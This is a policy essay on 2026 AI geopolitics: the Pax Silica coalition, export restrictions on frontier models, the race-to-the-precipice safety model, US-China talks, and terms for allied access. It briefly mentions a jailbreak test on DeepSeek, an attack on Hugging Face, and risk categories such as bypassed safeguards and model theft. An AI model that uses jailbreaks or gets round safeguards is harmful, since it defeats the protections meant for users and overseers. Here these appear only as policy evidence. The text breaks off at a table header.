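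Critics saw the EU's decision to join Pax Silica as submission. infoLibre's *La Unión Europea se une a la Pax Silica*, a Spanish version of an article from the French site Mediapart, calls the arrangement advanced "vassalage". It quotes the political scientist Benjamin Bürbaumer, who thinks Washington wants to secure the whole AI business, from raw materials to paying customers. "Vassalage" is too strong, because the declaration is not binding and the EU kept its own AI laws. But the critics are right that Europe gave political support without getting a promise of access in return.

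Two days after the EU joined, Helberg announced that 35 countries had signed the Declaration on AI Opportunity, a separate, looser text. Its signatories pledged to seize the opportunities of AI, favour regulation that helps innovation, cooperate more closely, mobilise private companies and share the resulting prosperity, according to ABC Color's *La alianza de EE.UU. para suministros de IA frente a China crece* (2026). None of these commitments entitles a signatory to use a particular model or to be warned before it loses access to one.

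Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* reports that Helberg, at the same event, called digital sovereignty "backward and counterproductive". In his view, states that build their own versions of American technology waste money on inferior copies. He has a point about cost, since few of them could afford to build a frontier model. But he assumes that members can depend on the American original, and Fable 5 was still switched off at the time. Omran Sharaf, a UAE assistant foreign minister, told Axios that his country wanted "strategic autonomy" through cooperation with trusted partners, and that it was too early to tell how export decisions like the Anthropic order would affect that aim.

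### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, ten members signed a further text: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints it in full. The text uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI, and mostly covers what the signatories should protect.

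It defines two categories, sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure. Sensitive technologies include goods, software, materials and knowledge essential to AI supply chains. A technology qualifies if a hostile actor could gain a meaningful military or intelligence advantage from it, or undue economic leverage over the signatories, or if its unauthorised transfer or misuse could seriously threaten their security. Critical infrastructure covers the ports, transport, communications and energy networks and digital platforms that AI supply chains rely on, if disrupting them or exposing their data would cause significant harm.

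A frontier model could easily count as a sensitive technology, because it is software whose misuse could threaten national security. The declaration would therefore support a government that wanted to keep the model from hostile actors. Access appears only in the preamble, where the signatories recognise the importance of promoting "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies". The text does not mention frontier models, set conditions for withdrawing them or create a way to appeal. As a result, Washington has a better case under the declaration for restricting a model than an ally has for requesting one.

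Another passage could be more useful to an ally. In it, the signatories call for "reducing excessive dependencies" through diversified supply chains and trusted capabilities of their own. Washington presumably had China in mind, but the wording also covers dependence on three or four American developers, so a government building a fallback could cite it to Helberg in its defense.

The signatories agreed to set up working groups and proposed five. These would cover regulation that favours innovation, the use of AI in important sectors, cooperation on supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and the security and resilience of AI. The security and resilience group could discuss access to models for cyber defence, although the text does not assign it that task. At the San Francisco meeting, officials discussed what the groups might deliver within six months, according to *Omran Sharaf participates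 in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026), a report by the UAE's state news agency, WAM.

The EU was missing from the ceremony. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) had reported three days earlier that EU countries were worried about vague definitions and their freedom to regulate. Key4biz's *Pax Silica, l'UE frena l'ampliamento del patto voluto dagli USA* explains that some governments wanted objective criteria for deciding which technologies counted as sensitive. They feared that without such criteria, Washington could impose restrictions and expect its allies to follow. They remembered the AI Diffusion rule, which would have divided the EU's single market. They also suspected that the working group on regulation would become a way to press for changes to European AI law.

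The Commission had asked for a note explaining that in the EU "super intelligence" means artificial intelligence, and a footnote in the final declaration attributes this usage to "some participants". The definitions remain broad. They describe the harm a technology could do but list no products and give no threshold, so two governments could disagree about whether the definitions cover a given model.

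Helberg told the Financial Times that the Commission, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands would sign the following week, according to the Turkish outlet Anews. EU governments did not authorise the Commission to negotiate until 11 November, and it was unclear whether it would get permission to sign in time for the ceremony. Key4biz's *Pax Silica USA e “dichiarazione di San Francisco”* reported afterwards that the Commission had not yet signed, and in late November The Standard still counted ten signatories. The four signatures therefore remain unconfirmed.

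Usefulness to the supply chain and willingness to work with Washington explain membership in Pax Silica better than democracy or a treaty alliance does. The UAE and Qatar, which have capital and energy to offer, belong without being democracies, and India belongs without being a U.S. treaty ally.

### China's organisation and the warning against joining both

China launched WAICO in July 2026. Countries that joined later include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and Vietnam, so it too mixes democracies with other states. It promotes "AI for All" and a greater role for developing countries in governing the technology. Caixin Global, a Chinese business publication, says Beijing wants a permanent body to represent the Global South. It interprets Xi Jinping's call for an order that no country dominates as a bid for leadership.

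Anyone can download the weights of the best-known Chinese models, so WAICO's members do not need special permission to use them. Beijing therefore has little exclusive model access to offer members, but it could give them better terms on data centres, financing or training.

On 14 August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of the Declaration on AI Opportunity. According to Brookings, the draft describes signing Pax Silica as a commitment incompatible with membership of "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Kazakhstan's double membership was an obvious reason for writing it. The draft was undated, and Reuters could not determine whether Washington would send it.

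Caixin Global goes further, reporting that the Trump administration assured Singapore in May that it would not have to choose between the United States and China, but that by August Singapore had received a letter telling it to choose. The two accounts conflict on whether the letter went out, and Brookings' is more cautious. Later events suggest that any ultimatum had little force. In November Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration, and within days its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, met Chinese leaders and spoke about practical cooperation on AI in health care and manufacturing. Australia, another signatory, agreed to a dialogue with Beijing on AI safety and governance. Washington was preparing its own safety talks with China that week, so objecting would have been awkward.

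The draft letter does not name China. Brookings points out that "duplicative initiatives" could also include a project by Japan, South Korea and Europe to build AI capacity together. If Washington applied the rule that broadly, allies would have to choose between Pax Silica and the shared fallback that Brookings recommends. This would affect most democracies more than a ban on joining WAICO, since few are likely to want to join.

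Asked about the San Francisco Declaration, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that China opposed closed groupings and dividing countries along ideological lines. China risks little by saying so, because overlapping membership currently benefits it. When a Pax Silica member also joins WAICO, Beijing gains contacts inside the American coalition without giving up any controlled technology.

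### Whether companies drive the blocs

Weymouth's theory describes the Gulf deals well, because the Gulf states provided money and energy and received chips. It fits Pax Silica less well, because members contribute minerals, factories and political support, but the declarations do not specify what technology they will receive. The examples of Kazakhstan, Singapore and Australia support Weymouth's claim that states can work with several coalitions, though the draft letter shows that Washington may try to stop them.

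The evidence on how much influence companies have is mixed. Business representatives were among the signatories in June, ABC Color reports, although Axios counts only countries. Helberg used to work for Google and advised the chief executive of Palantir, but that does not show whose interests he serves now. In San Francisco, Sharaf joined discussions with executives from the security company CrowdStrike and from The Boring Company, which digs tunnels. Neither company controls advanced chips or frontier models, and WAM describes the talks on the working groups as government-to-government. The organisers clearly listen to companies, but that does not mean companies run the coalition.

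The theory is weakest at explaining why blocs form. It starts from the premise that companies hold power outside state control, but Anthropic disabled its two best models within hours of receiving a letter from the Commerce Department. Washington did not need a coalition to restrain the company. Pax Silica's texts focus on economic coercion, supply disruptions and theft by hostile actors, and promise to protect private investment. Rivalry with China explains this emphasis better than fear of American companies does.

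The theory applies better to governments without their own frontier developers. Germany, for example, is developing an AI system for public services with OpenAI but will host it in the cloud of the German company SAP. This gives German authorities more control over their data, but OpenAI still supplies the model. Either OpenAI or the American government could decide to end the service, so it is hard for Berlin to separate the company's power from the government's.

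### Competition for users in other countries

Most countries will choose their AI systems on price, quality and reliability, regardless of what declarations their governments sign. Chinese open-weight models do well on price, and nobody can withdraw a copy that a user has downloaded. Emily Weinstein, a former Commerce Department official, told a Washington panel in June that China could often supply the infrastructure as well, free or at much lower cost. She compared this to the rise of the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, and warned that developing countries could come to rely on Chinese systems that don't work with American ones.

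There is little evidence of actual use. In late June, Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* reported that use of Chinese open-weight models had surged on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models through one account. Chinese models held several of the top places in its ranking. But developers who use OpenRouter can easily compare prices and switch, which makes them more likely than a ministry or a bank to choose the cheapest model. Axios attributes the surge to efforts to cut costs, so the surge doesn't show that the June order drove users away.

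By contrast, more than half of the governments' sovereign models with a disclosed base were built on Llama, from the American company Meta. Some of those governments chose Llama when Chinese models were weaker, and they may choose differently next time. A study cited by Weymouth found 97 Chinese cloud zones in 37 partner countries, mostly where trade with China was already strong. The zones show where China can offer services but give little indication of how many customers use them.

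Washington's supporters disagree about how to respond. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had set out the government's case for the Fable 5 order. But after the White House asked OpenAI to delay the wide release of GPT-5.6, he said of the strategy of winning the AI race through innovation, "We deviate from that strategy at our peril." Saif Khan, a former adviser to the commerce secretary, expected calls for sovereignty after the Anthropic order to push much of the world towards Chinese open-weight models, at least at the margin.

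Supporters of restriction can reply that giving defenders time matters more than keeping every customer. They can also point out that a company looking for a cheap customer-service model would not have bought Mythos 5 anyway. The administration could therefore restrict the most dangerous models and use the rest to compete for ordinary users.

This works only if users believe the rest will stay available. A bank in Nairobi that lost Fable 5 in June would have reason to doubt any American service, including those nobody considers dangerous. Daniel Remler, a former State Department adviser now at CNAS, said two weeks after the order that the whole industry was "frozen in place" as it waited for a clearer policy. The United States would lose fewer customers with a narrow restriction based on published criteria than with a broad one that nobody could have predicted.

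The two sides also disagree about how much time a restriction gains. Axios reported in June that two security evaluations showed Chinese systems had caught up with the best American models in cybersecurity. If so, restricting American models would mainly help their Chinese competitors. But later tests by AISI and Epoch AI still found a lag of several months. That is useful time for repairing systems, but too short to keep customers waiting for long.

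Countries that switch to Chinese models could lose access to the next version if Beijing forbade its companies to publish it. The companies have good reasons to publish while they are behind their American competitors, because free models win users who would otherwise choose American ones. A Chinese company that took the lead would have more to gain from charging for its best model, and a government alarmed by the model's hacking ability would have more reason to block its publication.

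### Where a split could hold

Chips are the easiest part of AI to divide between two blocs. Only a few companies can make the most advanced ones, and governments can count and license each shipment. Pax Silica includes the most important chipmaking countries outside China, except Taiwan. Its members include South Korea, which makes memory chips; Japan, which supplies materials and equipment; and the Netherlands, which makes the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon. Smuggling chips and renting computing power are still ways around the controls, although the Commerce Department's November rule limits large-scale rental by Chinese companies.

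The American side also needs supplies from China, which is the largest refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, with an average share of about 70 per cent, according to International Energy Agency figures cited by The Standard. If both sides cut off supplies completely, Pax Silica's members would have trouble making chips and China would have trouble getting the best ones, so each side has a reason to avoid a complete break. A Chinese breakthrough in lithography would change this by removing the main Western advantage. Caixin Global expects such a breakthrough to deepen the split in hardware, since China would no longer need Western machines.

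The same breakthrough would deprive Europe of its best bargaining position. Caixin Global argues that Europe is giving this leverage to Washington in return for almost nothing, and that it will last only if the EU uses it as a group instead of leaving decisions to the Netherlands, where the lithography company ASML is based. Acting as a group would be difficult even if the other members agreed on what to ask for, because the Netherlands has its own relations with Washington to protect.

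Cloud services can also divide between the two sides, because every data centre has an owner and a location where some government can enforce its rules. Alemanno's *Digital Sovereignty Is About Power, Not Self-Sufficiency* puts American providers' share of Europe's cloud market at around 70 per cent and European providers' share at 15 per cent. But the division may fall within countries rather than between them, since a country can put its defence ministry on an American service and let its retailers use a Chinese one.

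Models are much harder to confine to one bloc than hardware. Caixin Global argues that capabilities spread through open weights and distillation, and that no export regime can contain them. This is right about older capabilities but overstates the case for the newest ones, because closed models stay some months ahead and their developers can refuse service. Control over chips can also restrict the use of downloaded models. Running one as large as Kimi K3 takes dozens of linked chips, and in most Pax Silica countries those chips come from American companies. Washington could in principle make future chip licences conditional on not running Chinese models, but to enforce this it would have to find out what software thousands of foreign data centres are running.

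Incompatible standards could keep the blocs apart even if models moved freely between them. A hospital that has built its records, security checks and staff training around one supplier's tools cannot easily switch to another's, however cheap the model is. The EU adds a further set of rules to those of Washington and Beijing with its AI Act, which applies to any company that offers AI systems to users in the EU, wherever the company is based. Singapore is trying to keep its systems compatible with both American and Chinese AI, which costs more at the start but can delay the point at which leaving either side becomes too expensive.

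## Whether one democratic coalition would make the AI race safer

A democracy might accept dependence on Washington if a single coalition made AI less dangerous for everyone. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed such a coalition in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* and called it an "entente". Its members would secure their supply of chips, delay their rivals' access to them and build powerful AI quickly. They would share the benefits with a growing number of countries in return for political support.

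Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published a month before the Fable 5 shutdown, turns the idea into a policy programme. Anthropic argues that if American and Chinese developers are nearly level, they will feel pressure to release models early and skip safety work, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. A secure lead would give democracies time to set rules and Washington more influence in negotiations with Beijing. Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies could gain a lead of 12 to 24 months. To do so, they would have to close the gaps in chip controls, stop Chinese companies from distilling American models, and promote American AI abroad.

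All of these policies would also help Anthropic's business. Chip controls and action against distillation would hold back cheaper competitors, and export promotion would bring in customers. The Decoder reports that critics accuse the company of stoking fears to limit competition, while others point to its $200 million Pentagon contract. Anthropic may still be right, but its premises should be checked against evidence from other sources.

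In Anthropic's hopeful scenario for 2028, every leading AI developer is American and allies contribute chips, chipmaking machines and customers, so unity among allies matters most for hardware. The United States cannot keep advanced chipmaking equipment from China without help from the Netherlands and Japan.

### The lead and what its holder does with it

The argument works only if the lead is large, lasts, and is used for safety. In September 2026 Trump claimed a lead of at least a year, perhaps a year and a half, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. AISI and Epoch AI had measured a lag of roughly four to seven months for the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Anthropic itself wrote of "at least several months". Anthropic also thinks Chinese companies have started to keep their best models private, where outsiders cannot test them, so the true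 lead could be shorter. A lead of 12 to 24 months is therefore a goal, two to four times a present lead of about six months.

Anthropic expects computing power to preserve the lead. It cites a forecast that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Yet Chinese models have stayed within months of American ones. Anthropic attributes this to smuggled chips, chips rented in other countries and distillation. If it is right, the gap should widen in 2027, because the Commerce Department's November rule restricts large-scale rental.

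CNA's *US-China AI race* describes a different effect, in which the restrictions pushed Chinese companies to get more out of limited hardware. Anthropic replies that finding more efficient methods takes a lot of computing power. But the American lead also depends on paying customers. The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* (2026) reports that American models' share of the text processed through the OpenRouter service fell from about 70 to 30 per cent in a year, although American companies still dominate the expensive end of the market.

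The United States may also loosen the controls. It already licenses sales of Nvidia's older H200 chips to China, and Trump told Fox News in November that sales of the newer Blackwell chips could follow in two or three years, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. An ally that gives up sales to China to protect the coalition's lead cannot be sure the United States will do the same.

Some evidence suggests that an American lead is safer than a Chinese one. Anthropic cites a test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests made with a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 per cent for American models. The lead has also helped defenders. With early access to Mythos Preview, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025. But neither example shows that a longer lead would make American companies more cautious.

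The dispute over slowing down is a better test. In September Amodei called on developers to "pace the frontier". The Brussels Times reports that Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly endorsed the call, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, resisted it. Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" because it was ahead and meant to stay there.

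A country that slows down alone also loses some of its lead. If it is six months ahead and pauses for three while its rival continues, it has three months left. Amodei therefore combined his call for a slowdown with calls for tighter export controls and action against distillation. The Brussels Times points out that a slowdown that also bound China would preserve the American lead. China's foreign ministry dismissed the proposal as fearmongering.

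### How competition affects safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model of how competitors trade safety for speed. In it, n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

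Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, skill matters more and a team gains little by cutting safety.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning in a rival's place is worth s × e to the team. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

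s × e / µ = 1/n, which gives s = µ / (e × n)

In the model, teams take full precautions if µ, the importance of capability relative to risk-taking in winning the race, is at least the number of teams multiplied by their enmity. Otherwise, more teams or more enmity make everyone less safe. With µ = 1, two fully hostile teams each choose a safety level of s = 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. A third hostile team raises it to 67 per cent. If the two teams were only half as hostile, they would take full precautions and the risk would fall to zero.

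Adding teams to the race can raise or lower the risk. It can lower it because, when each team knows only its own skill, the less skilled teams take the risks, and with more teams it is less likely that one of them wins. At e = 0.5, going from two teams to three raises the risk from 19 to 25 per cent if µ = 2, but lowers it from 4.7 to 3.1 per cent if µ = 4.

Knowing more about rivals can make the race more dangerous, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners on safety. With two fully hostile teams and µ = 2, the risk is zero when nobody knows any team's skill, 33 per cent when each team knows only its own, and 42 per cent when both teams know each other's as well.

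### What a European developer would do to the race

A separate European or middle-power developer would add a team, but probably a friendly one. Armstrong and colleagues assume equal enmity between all teams, and mention varying it as a possible refinement. The third row of the table does this for the case where no team knows anyone's skill and µ = 1. The European and American teams do not mind which of them wins, but each is fully hostile to the Chinese team, which is fully hostile to both.

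| Teams in the race | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|
| The United States and China, fully hostile | 50% |
| The same two and a European team hostile to both | 67% |
| The same two and a European team friendly to the American one | 49% |

In this example, a third developer adds a great deal of risk if it is hostile but none if it is friendly. An ally that builds its own AI under an agreement with Washington is therefore much less worrying than one that builds it after a bitter split.

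A developer that is well behind may not affect the leader's safety at all. If everyone knows everyone's skill, only the gap Δ between the best team and the second matters. Suppose the leader chooses safety s. To overtake it, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, so it would succeed with about that probability. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s, which is worth s × (1 − e) to the second team. Overtaking is not worthwhile as long as s − Δ is no greater than s × (1 − e). The most safety the leader can afford is therefore

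s = Δ / e

This supports Anthropic's argument that a longer lead allows more caution, but it also shows that lower enmity has the same effect. A leader with Δ = 0.3 and e = 0.5 can maintain a safety level of 0.6. If a coalition increased the lead to 0.5 but also doubled enmity to 1, the leader could maintain only 0.5.

The second-placed team is also likely to be American, since OpenAI and Anthropic lead Epoch AI's ranking. A coalition of governments could widen the gap between OpenAI and China without widening the one between OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete for the same customers. To give either company room to be cautious, the US government would also have to get its own developers to agree on safety or pace.

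Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out uncertain information and a gradual race in which teams react to each other. It also assumes a single winner, whereas Anthropic expects a contest with no end point. The only harm it includes is an accident with the winner's AI, not criminals misusing a working system or a government using one for repression. It also omits safety methods that teams share and laws that bind them all. The model is useful for seeing which changes push developers towards more or less caution, but because of these limits its percentages are not forecasts.

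### Whether a coalition provokes its rival

In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark calls the strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences. If developers cannot yet control the systems they are racing to build, coming first may only mean having the first disaster. China may also race harder if it sees the coalition as an attempt to dominate it.

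The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures after the November chip rule. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese companies have ordered few H200s while they develop their own chips.

Anthropic replies that Beijing launched its main programmes for chip independence years before the export controls. China also has its own reasons not to slow down. The Brussels Times notes that China is adding electricity generation much faster than the United States, so a slowdown now would limit China just as this advantage grew. The coalition's controls therefore did not start China's effort, but they may have sped it up. In the race model, even a moderate increase in hostility could cancel the benefit of a longer lead.

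### Whether exclusive groups get in the way of common rules

Safety rules that cover only one coalition would leave its rival free to ignore them. Chinese officials use this argument against groups such as Pax Silica. But membership in such groups has not stopped allies from seeking wider rules. In September, 22 political leaders from 20 countries and the EU launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. According to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), they proposed mandatory testing, outside review and reports between governments on serious incidents. They also wanted the UN to consider a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency to set standards and check compliance.

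The signatories included the leaders of Germany, Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which are all Pax Silica members. The leader of Kazakhstan, which also belongs to China's rival organisation, signed too. Neither the United States nor China signed.

Supporters of a coalition can reply that a few countries with similar laws will agree on rules sooner than the whole world would, and that others may adopt the rules later. Anthropic hopes for something like this. But the leading country has to want rules, and Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Pressure to choose sides could also reduce the number of countries the rules cover. The Business Times' *The Trump-Xi truce stops at AI; who gets caught in the middle?* warns that more countries may then switch to cheaper, more open Chinese models.

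### Power that allies cannot check

Anthropic says that authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that AI may remove this limit. It makes the point about China, but any government with powerful enough AI could need fewer people's cooperation. The Decoder reports that in his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei worries about too few "fingers on the button" and wants democracies to avoid uses of AI that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries.

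A coalition in which one government controls everyone's access also leaves citizens of the other countries with no vote over that government. Canadian voters cannot remove an American president who cuts off the models their hospitals use, and Canada has no vote in Congress. Anthropic expects a commanding lead to make the United States a more attractive partner, but a longer lead would also leave allies with worse alternatives and Washington with less need to listen to them. Current Affairs calls Amodei's division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies "shockingly simplistic" and points to recent American uses of force. Even readers who reject the magazine's politics have to ask what would restrain the leading democracy if a future government behaved badly.

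American institutions place some limits on Trump. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, which reduced his freedom of action, and courts can overturn his orders. But these institutions serve Americans, and in June they had a reason to defend foreign users of Fable 5 only because American users had lost access too.

Supporters can also argue that Chinese control would be worse, and most democracies would agree. A second democratic supplier, such as the partnership in the Oxford plan, would let allies refuse American terms without turning to China. Creating one would be very expensive, but if relations with Washington stayed friendly, the race model gives little reason to think it would make the race more dangerous.

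### The talks between Washington and Beijing

Anthropic favours talks with China on AI safety and thinks they work best when the United States has a large lead. In the autumn of 2026, the US government tried to hold such talks while building its coalition. On 20 September, Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed how their governments could notify each other of serious AI incidents. At a summit in Washington later that week, Trump and Xi agreed to set up an incident channel and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on AI's risks and benefits. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

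The Tribune compares the channel with the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. Those two governments understood what a nuclear incident looked like, but Washington and Beijing have not said what counts as an AI incident or what each must tell the other. It is unclear, for example, whether Washington would have to tell Beijing about an attack like the one on Hugging Face in July, or how soon.

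The coalition and the talks then advanced within days of each other. Ten Pax Silica members signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November. The next day, the Commerce Department announced its rule on Chinese companies' remote use of chips. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent, whose department helped write the rule, also leads the talks with China, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

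Beijing protested but went ahead with the meeting. Xi called for closer communication on AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Afterwards, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. Trump announced they would also set up "joint guardrails" on AI.

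Neither promise is yet specific enough to check. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that VOA did not find the military understanding in any written statement from the talks, and that by 28 November neither government had explained how it would work. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of the guardrails. The incident channel was still not operating just before the summit. Officials had planned to discuss how to share methods for testing advanced models. Sharing methods would be safer than sharing results if rivals take more risks when they know they are close, as they do in the race model.

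Coalition-building therefore did not prevent talks with China, but the talks have so far required little of either side. The November record gives only weak support to Anthropic's claim that strength brings cooperation. An economist quoted by The Straits Times thought China wanted to stop a "spiral of additional export controls", which suggests that the controls gave Washington something to bargain with. Yet The Business Times reports that chip controls were not on the agenda in September. Beijing may also have kept talking because it sees Trump as a check on more hostile American officials, as an analyst told CNA, and that reason would not apply under a different president.

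Allies have no formal role in the incident channel or the dialogue. Trump met some of them in Manila before travelling to China, but that does not give them a say in what the two governments agree. Allies still benefit if the talks prevent a crisis, as they did from the 1963 hotline, and a channel between two governments can work faster than one with thirty members.

Washington also makes decisions that affect allies directly. It announced the new licence requirement for Singapore's chip imports the day after Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports an exemption for companies headquartered in the United States. At the briefing where he announced the guardrails, Trump also said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. If he carries this out, allies will not be able to offer data centre sites in return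 for access to models.

An incident could affect an ally even if it targeted neither the United States nor China. If China warned the United States about an AI agent attacking software that Australian hospitals use, nothing the two governments have announced would require either to tell Australia.

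## What an agreement on shared access would contain

Allies came closest to negotiating their own terms at the G7 summit in Evian, which opened on 15 June 2026, three days after the export order against Anthropic. Officials there discussed giving "trusted partners" access to the American models that the US government had just closed to foreigners.

### The trusted-partners scheme at Evian

Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* cites three unnamed diplomats. One said several delegates raised the idea around the summit's opening dinner, mainly with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Another said the partners could be countries or companies. If the US approved Germany, the German government could perhaps decide which of its agencies and hospitals needed the models. If the US instead approved a few German companies, the government might have no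 say, and its own cyber-security agency could get no access.

Accounts differ on where the proposal came from. CEPA credits Lutnick, while Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* calls it a compromise between American restrictions and European pressure. Diplomats who spoke to The National argued that it would serve Washington's own interest, because trusted partners could exchange innovations and so keep China from catching up.

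On 16 June, the day Reuters reported the talks, the partisan American outlet Human Events relayed a report that the administration would not give G7 allies access to Anthropic's best models (*Trump admin will not give G7 allies access to Anthropic’s most advanced*, 2026). The article is weak evidence because it is second-hand. Both accounts could be true if Washington refused to exempt the G7 as a group but would still consider selected partners.

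The leaders' published text was much more cautious. The G7 (2026) asked finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss AI's risks and opportunities with supervisors and companies, and its cyber experts to share more information about frontier models. Neither request settles who may use a model. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) quotes a further commitment to "impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing AI models, which governments could use as a basis for joint testing.

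The AI executives at the summit favoured a larger role for governments. OpenAI's Sam Altman told the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine," according to Stargardter's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access to Anthropic's*. He also called for an international forum to test models. Chatham House's *Macron’s Evian summit shows the limits Trump places on the G7* (2026) says the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind appeared to support equitable access. They could not override Lutnick's order, but they had commercial reasons to support wider access, which means more customers. Al Majalla also notes that common rules would spare a global company from meeting different ones in every market.

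French President Emmanuel Macron expected progress on access within weeks. Washington lifted the restrictions for everyone on 30 June, which removed the immediate need for an exemption. In early July an EU delegation was in the United States to settle what a technology dialogue would cover, how often it would meet and at what level. Axios expected the dialogue to cover frontier models, chips and cyber security. The Commission's spokesman said EU legislation was "not up for negotiation".

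The EU's ENISA, India's CERT-In and Britain's AISI obtained access case by case over the rest of the year. Another country cannot learn from these arrangements what it would have to do to get the same access.

### A right or a favour

CEPA warned in June that the scheme would make access a privilege that Washington could grant or remove at will, with allies competing for a place on the list. An ally with a right to access would know the conditions in advance, keep its access as long as it met them, and be able to make the supplier justify a withdrawal. Such a right can come from a treaty between two countries and be missing from a declaration with thirty signatories, as the Pax Silica texts show.

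The United Arab Emirates is the best example of a state that gained access through a bilateral bargain. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a framework with the United States for a five-gigawatt AI campus, which would use as much power as several nuclear reactors produce. In return, the UAE accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. Woodward and Rogoyski expect Washington to ask other states for similar concessions, including security commitments and purchases that fit American policy.

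Both sides got something they wanted, but the bargain did not protect the UAE from later changes in American rules, such as the November licence requirements for advanced chips. In July the UAE's assistant foreign minister, Omran Sharaf, had told Axios that partners should help design such controls, "rather than having something that gets imposed".

An agreement would have to specify which limits Washington may demand on other members' ties with China. Banning Chinese network equipment from the building where a model runs could prevent a leak. Banning a country from joining China's AI organisation would do little to protect a model that the country uses through an American company's servers. The agreement could therefore allow Washington to demand a limit only if breaking it would make a leak more likely.

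### The parts of an agreement

Woodward and Rogoyski want governments to seek assurances like those they already negotiate for energy and defence supplies. These would include published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and remedies. *Allies and partners* (Scott and Pan, 2026), a brief for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, also proposes security standards that the United States and its allies would write together. The table includes these proposals and the other parts a workable agreement would need.

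| Part | Effect on the risk of a leak | Effect on how far allies can rely on access |
|---|---|---|
| Published admission criteria | Keep out organisations with poor security | Tell allies how to get in and stay in |
| Levels of access matched to use | Leave few users with the riskiest access | Make refusals at the lower levels harder to justify |
| Security standards | Prevent thefts and hijacked accounts | Remove a common reason for refusal |
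| Rules against onward transfer | Keep the number of users small and known | None |
| Joint testing | Finds weak safeguards earlier | Lets allies prepare for new models |
| Notice and evidence before withdrawal | May slow the response to a real threat | Gives users time to prepare and object |
| Appeal | Little | Can reverse a mistaken withdrawal |
| Penalties | Deter careless users | Deter the supplier if allies can impose them |

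Washington would gain most from the first five parts, because they protect the model, and allies would gain most from the last three. This makes a bargain possible, but it also means Washington might accept only the parts that benefit it. An agreement with strict security rules but no rules on withdrawal would be much the same as the trusted-partners scheme, but would require more administration.

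Admission could work in two steps. A government would qualify by having laws against passing on restricted technology and a record of enforcing them. It would then nominate organisations, which would qualify by passing a security inspection and showing that they defend important systems or maintain widely used software. These criteria would avoid the need to define a democracy or an ally, so Switzerland could qualify without joining a military alliance, while a treaty ally could be turned down if its agencies were careless.

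### What each level of access risks

The access-risk matrix by Hurel and colleagues is a starting point for deciding who needs which kind of access. They built it from three workshops and consultations that involved 39 experts. A "high" rating means an attack would be significantly harder without that kind of access. "Medium" means the access helps an attacker but is not the main route, and "low" means it contributes only indirectly. The table shows part of the matrix.

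| Kind of access | Model theft | Bypassed safeguards | Accidental exposure | Access that outlasts permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
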